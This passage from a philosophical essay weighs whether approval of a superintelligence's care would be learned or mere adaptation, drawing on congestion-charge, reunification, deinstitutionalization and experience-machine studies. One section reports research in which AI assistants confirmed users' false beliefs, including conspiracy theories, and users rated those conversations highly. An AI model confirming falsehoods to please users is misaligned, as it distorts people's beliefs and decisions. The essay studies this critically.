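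People who still have a medical condition can also be about as happy as others and yet strongly prefer to be without it. Loewenstein and Ubel report that colostomy patients had moods similar to other people's, yet the median patient would give up 15% of her remaining life to be rid of the colostomy. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of theirs for normal kidney function. Poor measurement does not seem to explain the good moods. In one study, pocket computers prompted dialysis patients and healthy people to record their mood at random moments for a week, and the two groups' moods differed only slightly.

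Loewenstein and Ubel's explanation is that people care about things besides mood, such as meaning and the range of things they can do. An interviewer could therefore ask contented descendants what they would give up to regain self-authorship, as well as how they feel. If they would accept a life three years shorter or a tenth less income, they want self-authorship back even though they are happy. If they would give up nothing, they differ from the colostomy patients more than critics of care might expect.

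The medical comparison is limited because patients and the public agree that normal bowel function is better and differ only over how much, while there is no such agreement about self-authorship. Most patients also remember being healthy, so a cure returns them to a body they know how to live in, whereas descendants who left a superintelligence's care would enter a life new to them.

### East Germans after reunification

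A whole population's change of government is a closer comparison in some ways. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a Communist state that redistributed wealth extensively and intervened heavily in the economy. They then joined West Germany, which had a market economy and an elected government. Most Germans had not chosen which side of the border they lived on, so economists can treat the division as a natural experiment, in which chance separates people much as a researcher would by drawing lots.

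*Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) found that after reunification, East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. The difference remained when the 2005 working paper took into account economic incentives, such as what poorer East Germans stood to gain from redistribution. It was largest among older people, who had spent longer under Communism. The gap was closing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

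Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar found in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) that East Germans still favored redistribution more strongly than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed over time.

Elster's contrast between adapting and learning suggests that if East Germans had merely made the best of what was available, their attachment to state provision should have faded quickly once they had an alternative. Perhaps they had learned something about security that West Germans didn't know. That would fit the finding that older people, who had the most time to learn it, preferred state provision most strongly.

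Older people had also had the most time to form habits and absorb propaganda. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the research, gives both as possible explanations, because schools taught the virtues of Communism and people became used to a large public sector. Children born after reunification are further evidence that first-hand knowledge isn't a complete explanation, because Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar found signs that parents had passed their preferences on to them. These children may have learned about Communism from their parents, but they had never lived under it, so they couldn't know what it was like in the way that Paul thinks only experience can teach. People can therefore prefer an arrangement decades after it ended without having first-hand knowledge of it.

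Selection may have played a part too. Millions of people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who stayed may have been fonder of state provision from the start. Many East Germans also lost their jobs as factories closed after reunification. Some may have wanted a strong state because of their hardship in the 1990s, whatever they had thought of the East German state.

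We also can't tell from the gap which side was right, because growing up under capitalism is just as likely to have shaped what West Germans wanted as growing up under Communism is to have shaped what East Germans wanted.

Wanting a generous state is also different from wanting the old rulers back. In their first free election, in March 1990, most East Germans voted for parties that supported reunification. They rejected a government they had been unable to remove, but many still wanted much of what it had provided. People who left a superintelligence's care might likewise want to keep the medicine and the guaranteed income but insist on making the large decisions themselves. An interviewer who asked only whether they approved of their old life would miss that distinction.

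East Germans stayed attached to state provision even though their state was neither benevolent nor especially competent and punished people who tried to leave. A superintelligence would presumably provide far better, so attachment to its care could be stronger. But East Germans joined a rich country with working courts, parties and ministries. Descendants who took back control of the whole world would have no such country to join, and their early experience of governing could be much worse.

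### Families and the closing of institutions

In the second half of the twentieth century, several countries began to close the large institutions where many people with intellectual disabilities lived and to move the residents into ordinary houses with support staff. Researchers asked families what they thought before and after these moves. Before the move, families had usually been satisfied with the institution, and many fought to keep it open.

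*Attitudes Towards Deinstitutionalization* reports an early survey sent to 500 families of residents at Cambridge State Hospital in Minnesota. Among those who replied, 79% were satisfied with the institution's care and programmes, and 74% thought it was the best place for their relative at the time. Only 14% agreed with a court order to reduce the number of people living in such institutions. Families in Ontario went to court to stop institutions from closing because they doubted the community could provide the same care, according to Griffiths (2015).

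Families opposed the moves when they heard about the plans, but most supported them once they had happened. Owen (2015) reports that the psychologists Sheryl Larson and Charlie Lakin found this reversal when they reviewed 27 studies of parents' views, and that Tøssebro and Lundeby found much the same in 2006. According to a summary of Larson and Lakin's later review, *Parent attitudes about residential placement before and after deinstitutionalisation*, parents had been very satisfied with the institution but were even more satisfied with the community.

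More recent closures in Oklahoma had a similar result. Disability Scoop's *Community Living Skeptics Often Have Change Of Heart* reports that researchers interviewed 23 relatives of people who had moved into the community one to three years earlier, after 27 to 58 years in institutions. Fourteen said they had opposed the move at first but were now satisfied.

High satisfaction with an arrangement was therefore a poor guide to what these families would think after it ended. If the comparison holds, a cared-for population could be 79% satisfied and resist taking back control, yet be glad three years later that it had done so.

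But the families were satisfied both times, so they may just have got used to whatever their relative had. Learning would explain the change better if the relatives' lives had improved in ways that others could see, and there is some evidence that they did. Larson and Lakin found that residents' everyday skills almost always improved after a move, and Griffiths reports gains in independence, choice and contact with family and friends, though challenging behaviour did not always improve. TASH's *What Matters to Family Members when a Relative Transitions to Community Living* (2016), by Jennifer Jones and Kami Gallus, the professors who conducted the Oklahoma interviews, describes the six factors that mattered most in changing families' minds. People who can point to particular improvements have probably done more than get used to things, although it is easy to find reasons for a view one already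 holds.

Families may also have opposed closure for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the institution. Owen notes that the announcement of a closure can make relatives relive the grief of placing someone there years before. A mother who has told herself for thirty years that she had no choice may find it painful to hear that her son could have lived in a house down the road. Once he has moved and is doing well, she has less need to defend the old decision.

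Selection bias is less of a problem than usual because everyone has to leave when an institution closes, including people who would have stayed if they could. Families still choose whether to answer a survey, though, and those whose relatives did badly may be less willing to talk. Errors of memory are less of a concern where researchers asked the same families before and after the move, but the Oklahoma relatives reported their earlier opposition from memory.

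A more basic weakness is that the families visited both places but lived in neither, so they were judging someone else's life. For a cared-for humanity, this is closer to asking outside observers than to asking people who have left.

In Oklahoma, residents still had round-the-clock care and support in their new homes, so they were not returning to self-government either. They exchanged one form of care for another that left them more choice, and they didn't have to run a hospital or set a budget. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to combine a superintelligence's help with more human control, but we can learn little from it about how people would manage if the help stopped.

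### Who could leave a cared-for humanity?

The three versions of a cared-for humanity would produce very different evidence from people who left. If people could have control back on request, some might set up self-governing communities while everyone else stayed. Those who left would probably be unusually restless or ambitious, so their enthusiasm would be weak evidence of how the others would feel. In the version where people have lost the skills to govern themselves, those who left would first experience self-government done badly. If they were interviewed in their second year, during a water shortage they had caused, most might want to go back. Their answers would be based on life while learning to govern, which might be a poor guide to life in a society that already knew how.

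In the no-return version, nobody could leave, so we couldn't ask people who had left. Eyal's work on health suggests a substitute. To correct patients' ratings of an incurable condition, he proposes dividing them by the ratio of current to former patients' ratings of similar but curable conditions. Suppose, as an invented example, that current patients rate the curable conditions at 0.9 on average and former patients rate them at 0.6. The ratio is 1.5, so an incurable condition that patients rate at 0.75 would get a corrected rating of 0.5. We could likewise mark down the contentment of people who can't leave, using the judgements of people who have left milder forms of care.

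*The bias of adapted patients in practice* (Mosquera 2021) shows that Eyal's formula can produce counterintuitive results. Menzel objects more fundamentally to using it for incurable conditions. He argues that the value of a condition to patients is its value to actual people, and that if nobody will ever recover, the formula replaces patients' judgement with that of people who don't exist. This is a good objection if we want to know what life is worth to people who are already living it. It is less convincing when a generation is deciding whether to make its arrangement permanent, because that decision would itself prevent anyone from leaving, so the lack of complaints from people who had left could hardly justify it.

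The most informative evidence would come from people moving in both directions. Suppose a lottery sent some people from care to an established self-governing society and others the opposite way, and researchers asked both groups several years later which life they preferred. Choosing people by lot would deal with selection, and diaries from before the move would help with faulty memory. The pattern of answers would help to separate adaptation from a real difference between the two lives:

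| People who moved from care to self-government | People who moved from self-government to care | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer self-government | Prefer self-government | Self-government suits people better |
| Prefer care | Prefer care | Care suits people better |
| Prefer self-government | Prefer care | People come to like what they have now |
| Prefer care | Prefer self-government | People stay attached to what they grew up with |

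Colostomies fit the first pattern, with normal health in place of self-government. People who acquire one would give up some of their remaining life to be rid of it, and people who have had one reversed do not want it back, so the disagreement between current and former patients doesn't make anyone doubt that normal health is better. The families' change of mind is harder to interpret because their relatives moved only from institutions to community homes. We don't know whether families would also have come to prefer an institution if their relatives had moved there from a good community home.

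The answers could also change with time. The Oklahoma researchers interviewed relatives within three years of the move, but East Germans still differed from West Germans after 27 years. Someone three years out of a superintelligence's care might still judge her new life by the standards she had while in care. After thirty years, she might have taken on the standards of her new life and judge her time in care by them.

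## Do people approve of a new arrangement because they learn its merits?

Some families fought to keep an institution open and later praised the house that replaced it. They may have learned that the house was better, or they may have accepted it because it was there and the institution was gone. Both explanations predict the same answer on a questionnaire, but they make different predictions about whose opinions will change and when.

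If people approve of a new arrangement because they learn its merits, their opinion of it should improve as they experience its benefits, and they should be able to name something they now believe about it that they didn't believe before. But people can accept an arrangement as inevitable on the day it begins, even if they gain nothing from it and learn nothing new about it.

Status quo bias means favouring an arrangement because it is the existing one. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated it in 1988 by giving people imaginary choices and varying which option they described as the current one. More people chose an option when it was described as current. Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four of these scenarios with two samples of just over 300 Americans, and found strong evidence of the bias in three. Some of the best evidence from real decisions that affect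 a whole population comes from road tolls.

### Stockholm's congestion charges

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to cross the boundary of the inner city. Hardly anyone had asked for this. The mayor had promised not to introduce tolls, but the Green Party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. After the trial, 53% of voters in a referendum chose to keep the charges, and the city brought them back permanently in 2007. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson 2014) compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the charges. The survey percentages leave out people who didn't know.

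| Survey | Stage | Would vote for the charges |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Charges permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Charges permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Charges permanent | 68% |

In six years, a city that had been about two-thirds against the charges became more than two-thirds in favour.

The charges reduced traffic across the boundary by about 22% and congestion by 30 to 50%. Eliasson found that beliefs about the effect on congestion changed much less than support did, although most commentators thought support had risen because people learned that the charges worked. Those beliefs became somewhat more favorable when the charges began, but by 2010 they had returned to roughly their 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who said that the charges had no effect on congestion,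 support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among car owners who paid often, it rose from 15% to 53%.

People without cars changed their minds most about the charges' effects, and drivers who often paid changed theirs least, although those drivers had the best view of the traffic. People without cars may have learned from newspapers, since the share of articles favourable to the charges rose from 3% to 42% once the trial began. But they would then have learned what other people thought of the charges, which is a poor substitute for the first-hand knowledge that Paul's vampires claim to have.

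Many people also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive about the charges that year. In a 2007 survey about the same period, only 13% said so, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 percentage points. The first generation under a superintelligence's care might likewise say, sincerely, that they had never much minded the idea.

Eliasson considers status quo bias but prefers the explanation that people with no settled view of a new policy borrow one from something familiar that it resembles. People first saw the charges as a tax, then as an environmental cause, and the debate turned into a moral fight about cars, which put off even drivers who would rarely pay. After the referendum, the charges had democratic approval, and the government promised the revenue to a new motorway, which suggested that driving was acceptable after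 all. People then came to see the charges as a technical matter, like speed limits, which few feel strongly about.

This explains why support fell between 2004 and 2005, which status quo bias alone can't explain because the status quo was the same in both years. It also suggests how people could come to approve of being cared for without learning its merits or giving in. The public might start by arguing about whether humanity should govern itself and end up discussing hospital waiting times. Approval would then rise because people were answering a different question, even though they hadn't settled the first one.

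### Separating the causes in Gothenburg

Gothenburg introduced its own congestion charges in January 2013, which let researchers test these explanations against each other. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) surveyed people by post before and after the charges began. They looked at whether the benefits and costs had differed from what people expected, how the city used the revenue, whether people had come to see the issue differently, and whether their attitudes to the environment, fairness, taxation and pricing had changed. Some of these factors contributed to the change in attitudes to the charges, but the main cause was status quo bias. Benefits larger than people had expected explained none of the change.

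Eliasson's analysis of Stockholm's congestion charges is the clearest example of separating causes in this way. He divided people into twelve groups according to what they believed about the charges and how much the charges affected them. He then held support within each group at its 2004 level and let only the sizes of the groups change. The result is the level of support the city would have reached if only beliefs and self-interest had changed.

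Suppose, to take an invented example, that 40% of a city believes a toll works and 60% doesn't. Support is 70% among believers and 20% among the rest, so overall support is 40%. A year after the toll begins, half the city believes that it works. If support within each group had stayed the same, overall support would now be

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

If it is actually 65%, changed beliefs account for 5 of the 25 percentage points, and something else accounts for the other 20. As a further check, researchers can survey people before and after, and compare the benefits they expected with those they later report.

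Researchers often infer status quo bias by ruling out other explanations, as Hess and Börjesson (2019) did in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, a study of four cities. Support rises after charges begin, but they found that the main cause was neither a change in underlying attitudes nor a gap between how people expected the charges to affect them and how the charges actually did. They concluded that people were accepting the current situation. An unmeasured cause would produce the same result, but the researchers did measure the explanation that matters most here, which is that people learn about the benefits.

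They may even have given it too much credit. In an interview published by KTH, a Stockholm university, Maria Börjesson said that approving of the charges makes people more likely to believe they have worked, as well as the other way round. So when someone approves of an arrangement and can list its benefits, the approval may have come first.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, could be one cause of status quo bias. Suppose a congestion charge would cost a driver 20 kronor a day and save her time worth 15, and she counts every loss double. Before the charge begins, she opposes it because the gain of 15 is smaller than a loss that feels like 40. Once she is used to it, she opposes abolishing it, because she would gain 20 kronor but lose time that feels worth 30. She has learned nothing new, and her circumstances are what she expected. Börjesson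 and Kristoffersson (2018), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, suggest a related mechanism, in which people at first compare the charge with paying nothing, and later with what they usually pay.

People deciding whether to live under a superintelligence's care could be in the same position as the driver. They would feel the loss of self-authorship more than the gain in health and safety, while their descendants, who grew up with that care, would feel the loss of health and safety more than the gain in self-authorship. Each generation could prefer the life it already has, even if it could describe both lives accurately.

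Approval is not automatic. KTH reported that a year after the charges began, Gothenburg still had no majority in favour of them. A toll is also a much smaller change than handing over the government of the world, and people in both Swedish cities could remember driving for free. We can infer from these studies that approval can rise a great deal without people discovering unexpected benefits, but we can't infer how far it would rise after a much larger change.

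### Approval that comes within days

Support for the Stockholm charges grew over several years, so many things could explain it. Some opinions change too fast for people to have learned much. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), by the psychologist Kristin Laurin, reports three field studies of attitudes shortly before and after a change took effect.

The first concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. People surveyed just after the ban began thought it less inconvenient, and less of a threat to their rights, than people surveyed just before.

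In the second, Laurin surveyed 248 smokers in Ontario about a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. She asked them twice how much of their smoking they did in various places. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that smokers who answered again just before the ban gave much the same answers as before. Those who answered again after it began recalled doing less of their smoking in the forbidden places than they had first reported. They seem to have made the ban easier to bear by remembering that they had less to lose. People who had recently given up voting might likewise remember voting less often than they had.

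In the third study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump in December 2016, again in the week before his first inauguration, and again shortly after it. Their attitudes were more positive once he was president. This held for people who had wanted a different candidate and for people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. It also held whether or not they said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him.

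The presidency is the most convincing of the three cases because nobody can learn within a few days whether a president's policies are good, whereas a San Franciscan can learn within a day that carrying a flask is no trouble. The changes in attitude were modest, though. Someone who loathes a president slightly less than before still does not approve of him, and it would take much more than this to produce a population that sincerely declined to govern itself.

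An overnight change of opinion probably involves little learning, but a slow change doesn't necessarily involve much either. People may instead have gradually accepted the arrangement, as many in Stockholm seem to have done.

Nobody could survey people born into a superintelligence's care before that care began, but a researcher could survey them before and after a change in the arrangement. Suppose the superintelligence announced that from 1 March it would also decide what schools teach. If approval of this jumped in the first week of March, before any child had brought home a new textbook, people would be approving of the change because it had taken effect. The researcher could then study a change in the other direction, such as returning control of city planning to residents. If approval of that jumped too, it would be hard to treat people's approval of the whole arrangement as a judgement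 on its merits. If approval of the school change instead rose gradually, and only where schools had visibly improved, learning would be the better explanation.

### When people resist instead

People sometimes accept a restriction, but sometimes they want a thing more because someone is trying to take it away, which psychologists call reactance. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

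In the first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain liked lower limits more, and those told it was only probable liked them less. Nearly all of this difference came from frequent drivers.

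Laurin and colleagues then asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. Some read that the ban was certain, some that there was a small or a reasonable chance that officials would vote it down, and some read about no ban. Half of each group read about the United States and half about India. Americans who read that a ban in their own country was certain said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them. Those who read that it had even a small chance of being voted down said that using a phone mattered more. A ban in India had neither effect. This makes it unlikely that people simply took a law's certainty as a sign that it was sensible, since that reasoning would apply to an Indian law too.

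Each condition contained only about 25 to 30 people, who were reacting to a few paragraphs, so the size of these effects is uncertain. There is also some doubt about the theory behind them, which draws partly on cognitive dissonance, the idea that people change their attitudes to fit what they have done. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that students who freely chose to write in favour of higher tuition fees were no more likely to change their attitude than students who were told to write in favour of them. The evidence that people adjust to settled facts is better than the evidence for any particular explanation of why they do.

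If Laurin and colleagues are right, the no-return version of a cared-for humanity would encourage rationalization, because it would be certain that nobody could ever change the arrangement. In the on-request version, people would have less to rationalize. But Laurin and colleagues suspect that rationalization depends on how certain a restriction seems, and people might not see an offer to return control as a real option if no one had taken it up for two hundred years.

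Laurin's laboratory also studies what prevents rationalization. The UBC Magic Lab's *Rationalization* explains that rationalizing involves deceiving oneself, so it is harder for people who can catch themselves doing it. An interviewer could tell half of a group of descendants about the Stockholm drivers and the Ontario smokers, then ask the whole group whether they approved of being cared for. If the half she told were noticeably less approving than the rest, some of the approval was probably rationalization.

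Reactance also affects people alive today. AI may or may not take over humanity's large decisions, and many people hope to prevent it. Americans valued their phones more when a restriction was similarly uncertain. Some of today's attachment to self-authorship may be a reaction to the threat of losing it.

### The experience machine in reverse

The philosopher Robert Nozick designed the experience machine to test whether people care about anything besides how their lives feel. He first asked readers in 1974 to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. In his 1989 version, they could have the experience of writing a great poem or being loved, and would forget that a machine was producing it. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives refusal rates of 84% in a study by Dan Weijers and 71% in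 one by Hindriks and Douven, who used a shorter version. Many philosophers took such refusals to show that contact with reality is good for people in itself.

People cared for by a superintelligence would have real friends and real children, unlike people in an experience machine. But critics of both lives make similar arguments that a life can be pleasant and still lack something important, and they support this by pointing out that people today would not choose such a life.

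In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to say whether they would stay or return to their real lives. Roughly half chose to stay, even when nothing suggested that their real lives were unpleasant. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, nearly everyone should have wanted to leave it. De Brigard explained the result as a preference for the life people are used to.

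Status quo bias may explain only part of the preference for reality. In one study, 84% of people chose reality when it was their existing life, and in another, about 50% did when their existing life was in the machine. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, averaging the two results removes it. The average is 67%, which suggests that the bias inflates the preference but that most people would prefer reality without it. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different wording.

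Reluctance to leave the machine need not be a bias. A woman who left would lose her husband, her children and everyone else she knew. She may have learned that a machine produced them, but she has loved them for years, and anyone might hesitate to exchange them for strangers. Harman described this attachment, and it seems a good reason to stay. People who refuse to enter the machine may also be thinking of their families.

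Weijers tried to remove the influence of familiarity and attachment by asking people to choose on behalf of a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. Neither life was the stranger's status quo, and the people choosing had no relationships of their own at stake. They split fairly evenly between the machine and reality. This suggests that both influences matter in the original case, though people may also put comfort first when they choose for somebody else. Many parents, for example, want an easier life for their children than they would choose for themselves.

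Weijers also examined the reasons people gave, and found that 34% of those who refused the machine had rejected the terms of the question. Some, for example, worried that the machine would break down, though the story made clear that it wouldn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Guido Löhr found some failure of imagination in 39% of ordinary people who preferred reality, and in 46% of philosophers who did.

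Surveys about AI probably have the same problem. When CIP asked people to assume that an AI decides more accurately than humans, most still said it should never set the rules everyone lives under. Some of them may have objected to a superior ruler, but others may not have believed in one and were thinking of today's error-prone chatbots. The second group's answers would tell us little about what they would think of a superintelligence that really was wise and kind.

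### Discounting the preferences of people today

As with adaptation, if status quo bias is a reason to discount the later verdict, it is equally a reason to discount the present wish for self-authorship, because people today live in a world that humans run.

In another invented example, 80% of people today prefer self-authorship, but only 10% of their descendants do. If status quo bias is equally strong in both groups and they differ in no other way, the best estimate is that 45% of people, the midpoint, would prefer self-authorship without the bias. That is close to an even split, even though a large majority of each group prefers its own arrangement.

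The two groups would differ in other ways. The descendants would know what being cared for is like, and might have learned to like it for good reasons. They might also have lost abilities that self-government requires. Averaging the two groups' views removes a bias only if it is equally strong in both groups, and it might not be. Descendants who had heard of no other arrangement might be much more attached to theirs than people today are to their own, since people today have read novels about rule by machines.

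Preferring the status quo is also sometimes sensible. Someone may stay in a decent job because moving would be expensive, or because she couldn't get the job back if the new one went badly. People today have a similar reason to keep control, since they might be unable to correct a mistake about the superintelligence. This reason is strongest against the no-return version and weaker when people could get control back. It doesn't show that they would be worse off once the arrangement had proved safe.

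Some evidence suggests that people care about control even when neither option is already theirs. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) describes three experiments in which a total of 841 people compared algorithms and human agents that offered different amounts of control and different benefits, in financial and romantic decisions. People showed only limited dislike of algorithms as such. They cared about both control and results, and how much each mattered depended on the kind of decision. This fits the idea that some of the wish for self-authorship would remain after the discount, but someone's wish to choose her own investments or partner is poor evidence of how much she wants humanity to choose its own future.

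Eliasson saw that findings like Stockholm's could tempt officials to impose policies because voters will like them later, and he thought this raised troubling questions about democracy. If people tend to accept whatever becomes the status quo, their predicted approval supports a policy and its opposite equally, so it gives no reason to choose between them. A government could hand power to a superintelligence because people would come to approve, and the next government could take it back for the same reason.

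### What AI users approve of

People who ask an AI assistant what to do already hand over some decisions, though far smaller ones than a cared-for humanity would. Sharma and colleagues found, across more than 500,000 rated interactions, that users tended to give higher ratings to those with more potential to disempower them, for example by distorting their beliefs.

The pattern changes when there are signs that the harm actually happened. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message written by the AI that they later regretted. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up much less often than average. But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, they still gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Most of them kept believing what the AI had confirmed, including elaborate conspiracy theories, and some ended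 relationships or confronted people because of it.

The difference is probably that someone who sends her sister a cold message can see the reply and feel that the words weren't hers, while a false belief feels the same as a true one to the person who holds it. Approval is therefore a better guide to harms that people can notice. It is hard to say whether people would notice losing self-authorship. A bad decision by the superintelligence might be obvious to everyone, but if people gradually stopped thinking about public affairs, as Mill feared, no particular event would make them regret it.

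Expressions of regret were rare. Signs that users had acted against their values appeared in about one conversation in 5,500, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs in about one in 2,000. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they think the true rates are probably higher. A man who leaves his wife on an assistant's advice and regrets it two years later is unlikely to return to the old conversation to say so.

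The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that encouraged her to decide for herself. Conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have learned that the assistant was worth trusting, grown used to relying on it, or become more willing to discuss personal problems. The kind of person who leaves ratings may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues could not attribute the rise to any one cause.

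Longer studies can at least check whether people benefit from what they approve of. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of the psychological effects of sustained AI use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. One is titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. This counts against the idea that people rely on such advice because they have learned that it makes their lives better, though they may value it for other reasons, such as saving time or being able to ask at any hour.

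A thumbs-up given minutes after a conversation can't show what a person will think after ten years of asking for advice, or whether she will still be able to manage without it. To find out whether she had learned the merits of relying on AI or merely accepted it, researchers would need something like the Gothenburg survey over a much longer period. They would record people's expectations before those people began to rely on an assistant, then check whether approval rose along with the benefits or regardless of them. They would need to start soon, while many adults still remember making decisions without an assistant.

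## Whose standards should count when earlier and later people disagree?

Better research could remove some of the disagreement between people today and their cared-for descendants by correcting false beliefs on both sides and showing how much of each preference is habit. But the two groups might still disagree because they care about different things. Anyone choosing between self-authorship and care would then have to decide whose values to use.

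In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring in just the way he had feared, but he was happy and even seemed to approve of the change. Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether he chose rightly, and asks who wants to know and on whose behalf anyone could answer.

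A society can be in the same position. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul suggest that groups can have transformative experiences too, because groups have values and act on them. Adopting a new policy may give a company preferences that conflict with its earlier ones.

### Using one group's values

The simplest rule is to use the values of the people making the choice. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known illustration of it in 1984. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit a fortune from his aristocratic family, and he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he asks her never to consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if he ever loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist.

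Suppose he comes to her twenty years later and asks her to release him. She has a good reason to refuse, because his younger self foresaw this request and told her to ignore it. People today might feel about self-authorship as his younger self did, and think that a humanity that no longer wanted it would have lost what they most valued in humanity.

But the Russian is binding only himself. People who bound their great-grandchildren would be binding others, who had never held the ideal in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about people with dementia. If someone has changed so much that she is effectively a different person, holding her to her earlier instructions is like holding her to a stranger's. This worry applies more clearly to our great-grandchildren, who really will be different people.

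Present values can also give silly results when someone with different values has to live with the choice. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a man called Erik whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik's present values favour paying because he would love the trip now, but he probably won't enjoy it at ninety.

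Relying on later values gives a better answer in Erik's case, but it causes problems in others. In an example of Pettigrew's, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She would now find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But the job would probably teach her to value conformity, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now. If only later values count, she should join the police because the job would change her to fit it. By the same reasoning, people today should choose whichever way of life is best at producing people who like it.

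Sometimes later values don't settle the question. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will think it wasn't worth writing. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had written it.

### Adding the values together

Pettigrew had been trying for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, and knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued. His solution is a compromise between a person's past, present and future selves. Each self gives every outcome a value, U, and each self gets a weight, w. The weights add up to 1, and the overall value of an outcome is

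U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The person then finds the act with the highest expected value according to these overall values. Giving all the weight to the present self produces the young Russian's rule, and giving it all to future selves produces the rule under which Aneri should join the police.

Pettigrew averages the values of a person's different selves, but not their beliefs. All of the selves want true beliefs, so none of them can complain if she relies on the best evidence she has now, whereas a self could complain if she ignored its values.

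Suppose people today value self-authorship at 10 and care at 4. If they keep control, their descendants will value their own lives at 9, compared with 12 if people today accept care. People today get a weight of p, and their descendants get 1 − p.

- Self-authorship: 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p
- Care: 4p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 8p

Self-authorship and care score equally when p, the weight given to people today, is 1/3. Self-authorship scores higher when p is above that, and care scores higher when it is below.

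Each group of descendants rates only the life it would actually have. People raised in a superintelligence's care might think self-government sounds dreadful, but their opinion of it isn't counted, because they won't exist if humanity keeps control.

Suppose that both groups of descendants would value their lives at 9. Care then scores 9 − 5p, and self-authorship scores higher if people today have any weight. This is quite plausible, because people readily came to accept congestion charges and new homes for their relatives. If so, people today can follow their own preference without making their descendants less satisfied.

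When the descendants' scores differ, the result depends heavily on p, which is hard to set neutrally. Equal weight for every generation sounds fair, but the share given to today's generation then depends on how many later generations we count. It is a third if we count two, and less if we count more. In this example, care would win whenever we looked more than two generations ahead. Parfit defended the view that a person may care less about a future self with whom she has little in common. Applied to generations, this would let people today give their descendants less weight for no longer sharing their values, which would settle the dispute in favour of the present.

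It is also unclear how much past values should count. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. If friends invite her to join a band, her old ambition doesn't seem to count for much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people rarely give past preferences any attention, though the philosopher David Boonin argues that even the preferences of the dead matter. Our wishes will be past preferences by the time our descendants decide whether to go on being cared for. If we want them to give our wishes some weight, we should presumably give some to those of our own ancestors, even though many of them thought that kings should rule.

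Pettigrew also concedes that his method can give different answers depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. He proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that will ever matter to any of the selves. "Care" is therefore too coarse a description. People today mind whether humanity could take back control, even if their descendants wouldn't, so care with that option and care without it would need separate scores.

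### Strangers and scales

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Someone deciding whether to become a parent wants to see the parent she might become as herself, rather than negotiate with her as she might with a neighbour. Pettigrew embraces the picture of future selves as other people, saying in a blog post about his book that he should treat himself as "a corporate entity" made up of selves with different values.

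Paul's objection is serious for a single person, but it has much less force here because our descendants are other people. It would apply only to the first generation, who would live through the change themselves. However, the weights matter more when descendants are other people, because a generation that neglects them may be treating them unjustly, whereas a woman who neglects her future self is being imprudent.

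The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a second objection from Paul, which is harder to escape. Adding values together makes sense only if the numbers mean the same thing for everyone. A utility scale is like a temperature scale, in that the same facts fit many different sets of numbers. If we halve both of today's numbers, to 5 and 2, they still say that people today prefer self-authorship, and they describe each person's choices equally well. But the result changes:

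| Change to the invented numbers | Weight people today need for self-authorship to win |
|---|---|
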